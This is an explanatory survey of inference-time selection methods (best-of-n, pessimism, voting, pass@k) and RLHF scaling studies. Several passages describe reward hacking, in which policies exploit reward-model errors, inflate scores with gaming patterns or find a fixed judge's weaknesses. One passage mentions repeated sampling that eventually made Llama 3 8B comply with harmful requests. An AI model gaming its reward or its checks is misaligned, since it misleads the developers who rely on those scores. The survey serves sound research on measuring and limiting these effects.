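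Best-of-n avoids this disadvantage when a stricter measure of coverage, C∞, is small. C∞ is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers y. A modest n is then enough to find an answer the comparator would give, and the regret again shrinks in proportion to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. But C∞ can be much larger than C. Suppose the comparator gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, while the model gives A half the time and B once in 10,000 draws. Then C is about 3 and C∞ is 100.

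### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-n, a single number controls both how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the scores. The alternative from Huang and colleagues, called InferenceTimePessimism, adds a separate setting, β, for caution. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β), choosing the threshold λ so that the weights average 1.
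3. Draw answers again, one at a time, and accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/β is the largest possible weight. Return the first accepted answer, or one more fresh draw if n answers pass without an acceptance.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with β = 0.1 and R_max = 1. The threshold is then 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method accepts the answer scoring 0.6 with probability 0.2 and the one scoring 0.8 with probability 0.6. Best-of-4 would always return the one scoring 0.8.

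No answer can become more than about R_max/β times as probable as before, however large n is. This cap limits the damage from overrated rare answers while leaving the method free to examine many candidates. Once n is large enough, the regret is at most, leaving out constants,

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C · ε, which matches the limit for any method. Because n does not appear in the formula, the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Accuracy that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall with more draws, but not below that level. Developers do not know C or ε, so they have to find a good β by testing.

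The ideal form of RLHF instead weights answers by e^(r̂/β). Huang and colleagues note that this weighting can fail to meet the guarantee at any β. Imitating it at answering time can also take about e^(R_max/β) draws. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws, while the pessimistic method takes roughly 10 multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

### A tuned best-of-n did about as well

To test the method, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per prompt from small open models, then repeatedly sampled from those answers. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single answer. The standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 points for Mistral 7B.

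| Reward model | Mistral 7B, best-of-8,192 | Mistral 7B, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4B) | −12.1% | +4.2% | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22.5% | +25.4% | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +58.3% | +57.3% | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (8B) | +63.7% | +53.2% | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented best-of-n from making results worse with the weakest reward model, but it reduced Mistral's gain by about ten points with the strongest. Results depended far more on the reward model than on the search method.

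The comparison also favours pessimism because the researchers picked the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is tuned, and their theory explains why. Answers on these tasks are either right or wrong. If the model is right with probability p, and the comparator is the same model restricted to its correct answers, then π*/π_ref is 1/p for every correct answer. C and C∞ are therefore equal, and best-of-n meets the stricter coverage condition. Huang and colleagues expected pessimism to have a clearer advantage where quality comes in degrees, for example when a grader judges a whole proof as well as its final answer.

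### The reply: judge by win rate

Sriraman and Block accept the earlier proofs but dispute their assumptions about how to measure success and error. For open-ended requests, nobody observes a numerical true reward, only which answers people prefer. Squared error is also a poor measure for best-of-n, since multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not which answer is selected.

They therefore define regret as a shortfall in win rate against a single draw from π_ref. Their reward error, ε_pw, is the probability that the reward model and the true reward order two of the model's answers differently, with a tie in only one of them counting as half an error. They measure coverage by how much of the comparator's probability exceeds M times the model's own:

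E_M = sum over all answers of max(0, π*(y) − M · π_ref(y))

In the earlier example with answers A and B, E_10 is only 0.009, because the comparator seldom gives the rare answer that made C∞ so large.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most n · ε_pw + E_n. Sriraman and Block prove that any search method has, in some cases, a regret of at least about the minimum of M · ε_pw + E_M over M, so best-of-n is nearly optimal when n is chosen well. InferenceTimePessimism loses its guarantee under this measure, and even with the best β its regret can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of a simpler method. This is because its weights depend on the size of the gaps between scores, while a win rate depends only on the order of the scores.

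A toy case with three possible answers shows why the measure matters so much.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rank by reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 49% | 10 | 2nd |
| Ordinary | 50% | 9 | 3rd |
| Dangerous | 1% | 0 | 1st |

The reward model's only mistake is to put the dangerous answer first. Best-of-n returns that answer whenever it turns up among the n draws, with these results:

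| n | Chance of the dangerous answer | Average true reward | Win rate against a single draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 9.40 | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 9.54 | 69% |
| 16 | 15% | 8.51 | 64% |
| 64 | 47% | 5.26 | 40% |

Best-of-16 is clearly better than a single answer by win rate but clearly worse by average reward. A dangerous answer and a slightly inferior one each count as one lost comparison, but the dangerous answer lowers the reward by ten points and the inferior one by only one. The best n is 6 by win rate and 3 by average reward.

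Rare answers that are exceptionally good also add little to a win rate, since an answer that already beats nearly everything has little left to gain. The cases that Huang and colleagues used to show best-of-n's weakness depend on rare answers with extreme rewards, which Sriraman and Block point out barely affect a win rate.

Best-of-n still gets worse by either measure when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n answers, keeps the top n/M by score and returns one of those at random. With n = 1,024 and M = 64, it picks from the top 16. Its regret is at most about

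E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/n

so extra draws only improve the guarantee. In the toy case with M = 4 and a very large n, the variant picks from the top quarter of answers, of which one in 25 is dangerous. The average reward is then 9.6 and the win rate 72%, slightly better than best-of-n at any n.

The variant removes the harm from drawing more answers, but it does not correct the reward model. With M = 100 in the toy case, it would keep only the top 1% of answers and return the dangerous one almost every time. Developers therefore have to choose M as carefully as n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers don't need protection against a large n. They support the variant with proofs but no experiments.

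The two papers are compatible. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers conclude that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. When quality comes in degrees, the better measure depends on the application. Win rate suits a writing assistant, where even the worst answer does little harm, but not medical advice, where it would hide the most serious errors.

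### How to find the right n

In October 2026 Schweisthal and colleagues showed on GSM8K that the best n cannot be determined from the reward model's own scores. They used 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test questions. For three small models paired with an OASST reward model, the score of the chosen answer rose with n while accuracy peaked and then fell.

Their method for finding the peak needs only one answer of known quality per prompt, such as a past answer that a user rated. For each prompt, the developer samples more answers from the model, scores them with the reward model, and estimates the share q of the model's answers that score below the rated one. Best-of-n would make the rated answer about n · q^(n−1) times as probable, so its rating gets that weight in the average. For n = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.8, and a median answer gets 0.06.

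Weighted ratings alone give a noisy estimate, so the researchers combine them with a model that predicts ratings. For each prompt, the estimate is

predicted rating of the best-of-n winner + weight × (actual rating − predicted rating of the rated answer)

The second term cancels the prediction model's errors on average, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Without that correction, predictions for the three models with the OASST reward model were off by 2 to 10 percentage points at n = 256. The predictions' confidence intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true accuracy.

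The corrected estimates were nearly right on average but imprecise when n was large. With 3,973 rated answers, the 95% confidence intervals at n = 256 were 22 to 36 points wide and contained the true accuracy only 85% to 90% of the time. Best-of-256 mostly returns answers from the top 1/256 of the model's output, and only about 16 of the rated answers would rank that high. A developer can therefore check a small n with fairly few ratings but needs far more to justify a large one.

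Because of this uncertainty, the more cautious of Schweisthal and colleagues' two selection rules uses a lower confidence bound. It falls back to a single answer if no n shows a convincing improvement. In their tests, it chose a harmful n less often than the other rule, which takes the highest estimate.

### Adjusting caution to the prompt or the answer

A single n for all prompts is a compromise, since a reward model may be reliable on one question and easy to fool on another. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the amount of caution for each prompt. They weight answers by

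[1 + (α − 1) · r̂/τ]^(1/(α−1))

where τ sets how strongly the scores count. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of RLHF. At α = 2, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, as in InferenceTimePessimism. The method looks at the highest scores for the prompt and moves α towards 2 when many of them crowd near the maximum. When high scores are rare, it moves α towards 1, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the few answers that stand out.

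Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Best-of-n often declined at large n, and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided that decline and reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism. In some pairings of model and reward model, however, it only matched best-of-n, and in others it only matched InferenceTimePessimism. Its estimate of the tail is also noisy with fewer than about 50 answers.

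Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply caution to individual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does this badly for unusual answers, so a large error suggests that an answer is unlike those the reward model learned to score. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward score, then picks the highest-scoring answer as usual.

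They trained the network on answers to GSM8K questions and tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an OASST reward model. The table lists accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Choose by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

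On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by nearly 10 points at n = 512, but by only 3.3 points when each method used its best n. The paper's larger figure, a 15.5% relative gain, comes from comparing the new method at its best n with best-of-n at n = 512. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so relying less on a poor reward model accounted for much of the benefit there.

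Formatting may account for part of the gain. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and did not give the final number in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. A simple format check would also have rejected it, with almost no compute.

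## Does RLHF improve with scale? The GLM experiments and ByteDance's answer

The search methods of 2025 and 2026 try to get more out of a fixed reward model at inference time. Developers can also scale up RLHF itself by using a larger policy, a larger reward model, more prompts or more sampled answers per prompt. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested all four in *Does RLHF Scale?* and found modest gains that came early and then levelled off, whereas extra compute in pretraining brings predictable improvement.

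### More than 20 models, modest gains

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with policies and reward models of 9B, 32B and about 200B parameters. Each reward model covered every kind of task. For open-ended chat, about 40% of the data, it learned from pairs of answers, as reward models usually do. For mathematics and code, it learned to predict whether an answer was correct.

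During training, the policy generated up to 16 answers to each prompt. The reward for an answer was its score minus the average score for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. The researchers used both PPO and GRPO, a simpler algorithm that uses these relative scores instead of PPO's separate network for estimating expected reward.

After SFT, the 9B policy averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks: MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). The table gives its average after reinforcement learning.

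| Reward model | Algorithm | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B | PPO | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| 9B | GRPO | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| 32B | PPO | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| 32B | GRPO | 53.6% | 53.9% |

The best run gained 3.2 points. Most of the benefit from extra answers came from going from one to four per prompt. Going from 4 to 16 added about a point with the small reward model and 0.1 to 0.3 points with the large one, which may be noise. At four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 to 1.6 points. The gains varied by benchmark. GPQA rose from 27.8% to as much as 33.9%, while MMLU ended between two points below and one point above its starting score.

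As training went through more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and then hardly moved. Larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a 32B reward model, the 9B policy gained an average of 4.4 points on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA, while the 200B policy gained 1.9.

Best-of-n with the same reward model improved reasoning scores considerably more than training did. As with WebGPT, some gap is expected because best-of-n makes more attempts. But the reward model could evidently select better answers than the policy learned to give. Either training used the reward model's scores poorly, or those scores became less reliable as the policy's answers changed.

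### Do larger policies really gain less?

The result for larger policies is the most worrying for developers, but it has at least three possible explanations besides a limit of RLHF itself.

The reward model stayed the same while the policies grew, and a 32B reward model is less likely to catch the mistakes that a 200B policy still makes. But gains also shrank with policy size under a 200B reward model, which was never smaller than the policy, so an undersized reward model doesn't fully explain the trend. Larger policies were still closer in size to that reward model, and two reward model sizes are too few to show what happens when the policy and reward model grow together.

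Strong models also have less room to improve on a benchmark. The 9B policy started at 32.3% on the three reasoning benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points would match that share if it had started at about 71%, and would match the 9B policy's gain in log-odds if it had started near 88%. Both starting scores are high for a fine-tuned model from 2024 on these benchmarks, so lack of room probably explains only part of the difference.

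The reward mixed preference with correctness, and most of the benchmarks measured correctness, so these experiments are mainly about a learned estimate of whether an answer is right. The one test of general preferences was a subset of AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark. On that subset, the smaller reward model did clearly better, and sampling 16 answers lowered the score. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the preference data.

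Later evidence on policy size is mixed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, increasing model size from 1B to 4B parameters improved the base model but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH. Adding mathematical text to pretraining increased that gain substantially. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared 1.5B, 3B and 7B models on tool-use tasks. The larger models learned faster, and their lead widened during training. The rewards included a plain signal for completing the task, so a larger policy had more to gain from learning and less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

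### ByteDance: choose the prompts, and make the reward harder to fool

ByteDance's Seed research team found the same plateau and looked for its cause in the training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million new prompts to the one million they already had. After RLHF, their 25B model's overall test score was 37.7 with either the original or the larger set. The score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

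Their reward system used verifiers to check answers directly where possible, for example by running code in a sandbox. For other tasks, it used a generative reward model, a language model that outputs its judgment as text instead of through a special scoring layer. The model compared the policy's answer with a reference and returned a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning they were equally good. The reference was a known solution for reasoning tasks and, for everything else, the best of several SFT answers as ranked by an ordinary reward model.

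About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should mean that the policy's answer was better than the reference. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. These problems were more common and more severe at higher scores.

ByteDance's researchers therefore normalized scores within each subject, so that no subject dominated, and kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. They call this selection Pre-PPO. They also changed the order of training, starting with code, then adding mathematics and finally the other tasks.

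The two changes together raised automatic test scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points over standard RLHF on the original million prompts. The 150B model gained more in human grading, where its score rose from 64.4 to 67.6. On the harder of the two automatic test sets, prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1 of the 150B model's 1.4-point gain.

These results raise the plateau but don't remove it. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%, so the method found about half a million useful prompts among five million, with no obvious way to get more. The results also don't contradict the finding about policy size. The improvements were similar at 25B and 150B, but they are improvements over ordinary RLHF, whereas Hou and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT.

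It is also uncertain why low-scoring prompts help. They are harder, so the policy has more to learn from them, and they are less open to reward hacking. The experiment selects for both properties, so it can't separate their effects.

The evidence on reward hacking is clearer, because the team tracked test scores separately for each kind of reward. Training helped for longer when the reward depended more firmly on a correct answer. On tasks with verifiers, scores rose throughout training. With the generative reward model and a known solution, they rose until about step 2,800. With an ordinary reward model, or a generative one that had only an SFT answer for comparison, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell.

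Shen and colleagues also blame falling variety. As training went on, the policy's answers to a prompt became more alike, which left reinforcement learning with fewer differences to learn from. They compared the answers' scores with the number of edits needed to turn one answer into another. Verifiers gave clearly different scores even to nearly identical answers, as one would expect when a single wrong character can break a program. The generative reward model without known solutions mostly separated answers that differed a lot. They hypothesize that a policy that learns these coarse differences first loses variety before it can learn the finer ones, which is why they emphasized code and mathematics early in training. Their measurements are compatible with this hypothesis, but they did not test it directly.

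Shen and colleagues found that RLHF performed only about as well as drawing five answers from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest. This is close to the rough estimate for WebGPT, where reinforcement learning did as well as picking the best of about four samples.

### Do preference models improve with more data and more parameters?

If the reward model is the bottleneck, a better one should raise the plateau. The obvious ways to improve it are to collect more comparisons and to make it larger.

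How much a reward model gains from more preference data depends heavily on the dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. The larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, more data often failed to improve scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from the SafeRLHF dataset outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

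They also describe reward models as robust to wrong labels, because flipping 30% of the labels left the models with 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. But guessing already gives 50%, so a model that drops from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy while losing about a third of its advantage over chance.

The variety of the training data also matters more than its volume. Hou and colleagues found that reward models trained on mathematics problems worked better when a dataset of a given size had more questions and fewer solutions to each. The scaling rule from Aouad and colleagues implies that extra comparisons bring slow progress even when the data is well chosen.

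The largest test of scale comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and trained models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters. What scale bought depended on what the reward model had to judge:

| Type of test | Example | Effect of more data and larger models |
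| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer that is off-topic or contains a planted error | Steady improvement at every size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution to a mathematics problem | No improvement at 1.5B, some at 7B, consistent improvement at 72B |
| Subjective | Predicting which answer a person or GPT-4 preferred | No improvement with more data, and little difference between 7B and 72B |

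Style explains part of the last row. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Further training mostly raised the second figure, so the model came to rely less on length. Crowdworkers and GPT-4, whose choices served as the correct answers in two of the subjective tests, still favoured certain styles, so a reward model that relied less on style agreed with them less often. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B one, but more training data still didn't help.

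A flat line on a subjective test therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has stopped improving. Wang and colleagues also used their model as the starting point for a 72B reward model in Alibaba's RLHF pipeline. Training a policy with this reward model, rather than one built without their model, raised its creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1 and its code score from 56.6 to 64.5. Its score on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark known to favour long answers, rose only from 90.9 to 91.0. The team thinks better annotation will do more for subjective tasks than more pretraining data.

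Other experiments trained policies against reward models of several sizes, and larger ones generally helped. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7B policy was about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when trained with a 72B reward model than with a 7B one. Training with the smaller reward model also made the policy's answers keep getting longer. On code, though, reward model size changed results by less than 1%. In *CodeScaler* (2026), policies trained with code-specific reward models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding benchmarks, a gain of about 1.4 points for each doubling of reward model size.

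How a reward model is trained can matter more than its size. In the *CodeScaler* comparison, the policy averaged only 29.3 with an older 8B reward model, six points lower than with the new 1.7B model. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a 7B reward model pretrained to detect differences between the outputs of different policies. A Llama 3.1 policy trained with it scored 6.7% higher across 20 benchmarks than one trained with a 72B reward model derived from WorldPM.

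### Rubrics: turning one judgment into many small ones

A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and it brings some of the firmness of a verifier to questions that have no single right answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and write 7 to 20 criteria. A second model then judged the policy's answers against them. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

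reward = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is that criterion's weight. With a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", this becomes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Adding up fixed rubric weights can give an unsafe answer about half the credit. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 for safety. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that calculated correctly and then recommended the full 780 could fail the criteria on the safe dose (1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the risk of overcorrection (0.9), but still earn 2.7 out of 5.3, or 0.51. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric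 and asking for one overall score, which lets a serious error outweigh several small successes.

They trained a 7B policy on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Overall score from the judge, with no extra information | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
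| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. But the test favours the method, because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test without that problem, training with rubrics beat training with a plain score by up to 7% in relative terms. Rubrics can also supplement verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with verifiable rewards for closed ones did better than using either alone.

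### Reward models that write out their judgments

Generative reward models can also write their own criteria. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so running it again is useless. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B model that writes principles suited to the question, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Each run can produce different principles, and adding up the scores from as many as 32 runs gives a finer and more accurate judgment. In comparisons with models of up to 671B parameters, this could improve results on reward model benchmarks more than using a larger model.

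A reward model that is more accurate on a benchmark doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They fine-tuned a 32B model to predict Reddit users' votes on stories and treated its verdicts as the gold standard. They then trained judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters to reproduce those verdicts, some answering immediately and others writing out their reasoning first. They used each judge's preferences to train policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters with an online form of DPO, which keeps drawing new pairs of answers from the current policy.

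The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained the policy that the gold model rated higher. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. One version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

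Using a larger judge helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With judges that answered immediately, a 4B policy trained with a 14B judge reached a peak rating of 1,719, almost matching the 1,736 of an 8B policy trained with a 4B judge. With 4B judges that reasoned first, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8B policy peaked after about 130 steps, the 4B policy after about 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. This may be because a stronger policy finds a fixed judge's weaknesses faster, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

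The ratings may be a poor measure of story quality. The gold model was itself a judge that answered immediately, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as other judges of that type. When a different 235B model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of the highly rated runs, with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

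## Drawing many answers when correctness can be checked

A short story can't be marked correct or incorrect, so Raychev and colleagues could only compare one model's judgment with another's. For some tasks, a developer can run a program against test cases or use proof-checking software to confirm every step of a formal proof, and keep drawing answers until one passes. This works very well if the check is reliable, but the gains stop early if the check accepts some wrong answers, or if the developer has to use a vote or a reward model to choose an answer instead.

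### Pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 250.

Researchers don't know p, and putting the measured success rate into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. The standard estimator instead draws N answers, counts the c correct ones, and works out how many of the possible groups of k would contain at least one of them:

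pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three answers contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 53%. Putting 20% into the first formula would give 49%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

The samples must be separate attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes counting the test cases run on a single submission as separate samples. A program that passes nine out of ten tests counts as one failed attempt.

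### From one attempt to 10,000

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. They stopped at 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, because each attempt was a full session in which the model explored and edited a codebase.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
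| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

The best system of the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite issues in one attempt. Sampling several answers could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

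In the 56% figure, an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the repository's tests, so the same tests were used to choose the answer and to grade it. A developer with a new bug would get this benefit only if tests that can recognize a correct fix already existed. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent outcomes when run repeatedly on the same code, but excluding those issues changed the results little.

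Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of pass@k roughly follows a power law:

log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^b

where a and b are negative constants fitted to each model and task. On MATH, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. If the law held exactly between those two points, b would be −0.54, and each doubling of the attempts would remove about 30% of the remaining failures. The fit was good for most models and tasks but poor for some, including this model on formal proofs.

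### Why the average rises so slowly

A single problem behaves quite differently. If the model solves it 1% of the time, going from 100 attempts to 200 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to 13%, and 1,000 attempts cut it to 0.004%. The average improves more slowly because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that a benchmark has equal numbers of four kinds of problem, which a model solves 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time:

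| Attempts | 10% problems | 1% problems | 0.1% problems | 0.01% problems | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

With each tenfold increase in attempts after the first ten, the model finishes solving one kind of problem and starts solving the next, so the average rises by about 24 points.

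*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows when repeated sampling produces a power law. For large k, −log(pass@k) shrinks in proportion to k^(−s) if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(s−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, no other distribution gives that result. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then s = 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). A smaller s means more problems are nearly impossible for the model.

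Experiments on MATH problems confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts, while the average across problems follows a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception in experiments on getting models to comply with harmful requests. Every prompt eventually worked on it, so there was no cluster of nearly impossible prompts, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

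### Finding a right answer and choosing it

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Without a checker, the correct answer still has to be identified. The usual method for problems with a short final answer is majority voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced as "self-consistency". The model reasons through the problem many times, and the most common final answer is selected. With 40 samples, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

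The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote is almost always right. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large enough vote is almost always wrong, and a single attempt would be right more often. The accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

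Brown and colleagues tried voting, best-of-n with a learned reward model, and a vote weighted by reward score. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised pass@k by more than 15 points, but the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

One possible explanation is that many of the right answers were lucky guesses, which no method could have recognized. Brown and colleagues checked this by reading 105 of the same model's GSM8K solutions that had reached the right answer. The reasoning was correct in over 90% of them, even on problems the model seldom solved, so a better verifier would have had correct reasoning to detect. But they checked only school-level problems and one fairly capable model. Guessing could still account for much of the 57% that the tiny Pythia-160M reached on MATH.

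*Best-of-Majority*, a method from Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), combines voting with a reward model:

1. Draw N solutions and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the N solutions is below a threshold.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest reward score, or the top k if the task allows several submissions.

The threshold removes the rare answers, on which reward models are least reliable. Di and colleagues prove that voting can fail however many samples it uses, even when weighted by a perfect reward model. Their method, Best-of-Majority, avoids both that failure and the decline of best-of-n at large N if the reward model is accurate enough and the threshold suits the problem. They tested it with a 4B Qwen3 model on problems from AIME 2024, using up to 2,000 samples. Voting performed poorly throughout, and best-of-n tended to decline as N grew. Best-of-Majority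 beat both from 200 samples upward and lost little at larger N.

This makes large sample sizes safer but doesn't close the gap with pass@k. The threshold in most of these tests was 0.5%, so the method discards a right answer that turns up once in 1,000 attempts. Pass@k keeps rising at large k because it counts answers that rare.

### A checker that accepts wrong answers sets a ceiling

Tests avoid this difficulty because they check each answer separately, however rare it is. But a wrong program can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limits accuracy no matter how much computation is used.

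Suppose that a model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. The developer samples until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is then

p / [p + (1 − p) · f]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If the checker's false-positive rate f is 10% and a weak model is right 20% of the time, then out of 100 answers the checker accepts the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 71% of the time. The weak model's accuracy is 58% with up to five attempts, 69% with ten and 71% with a million. It never reaches the 80% that a strong model achieves with one attempt and no checker. Matching that would require a false-positive rate of 6.25% or less. The same 10% checker would raise the strong model to 98%.

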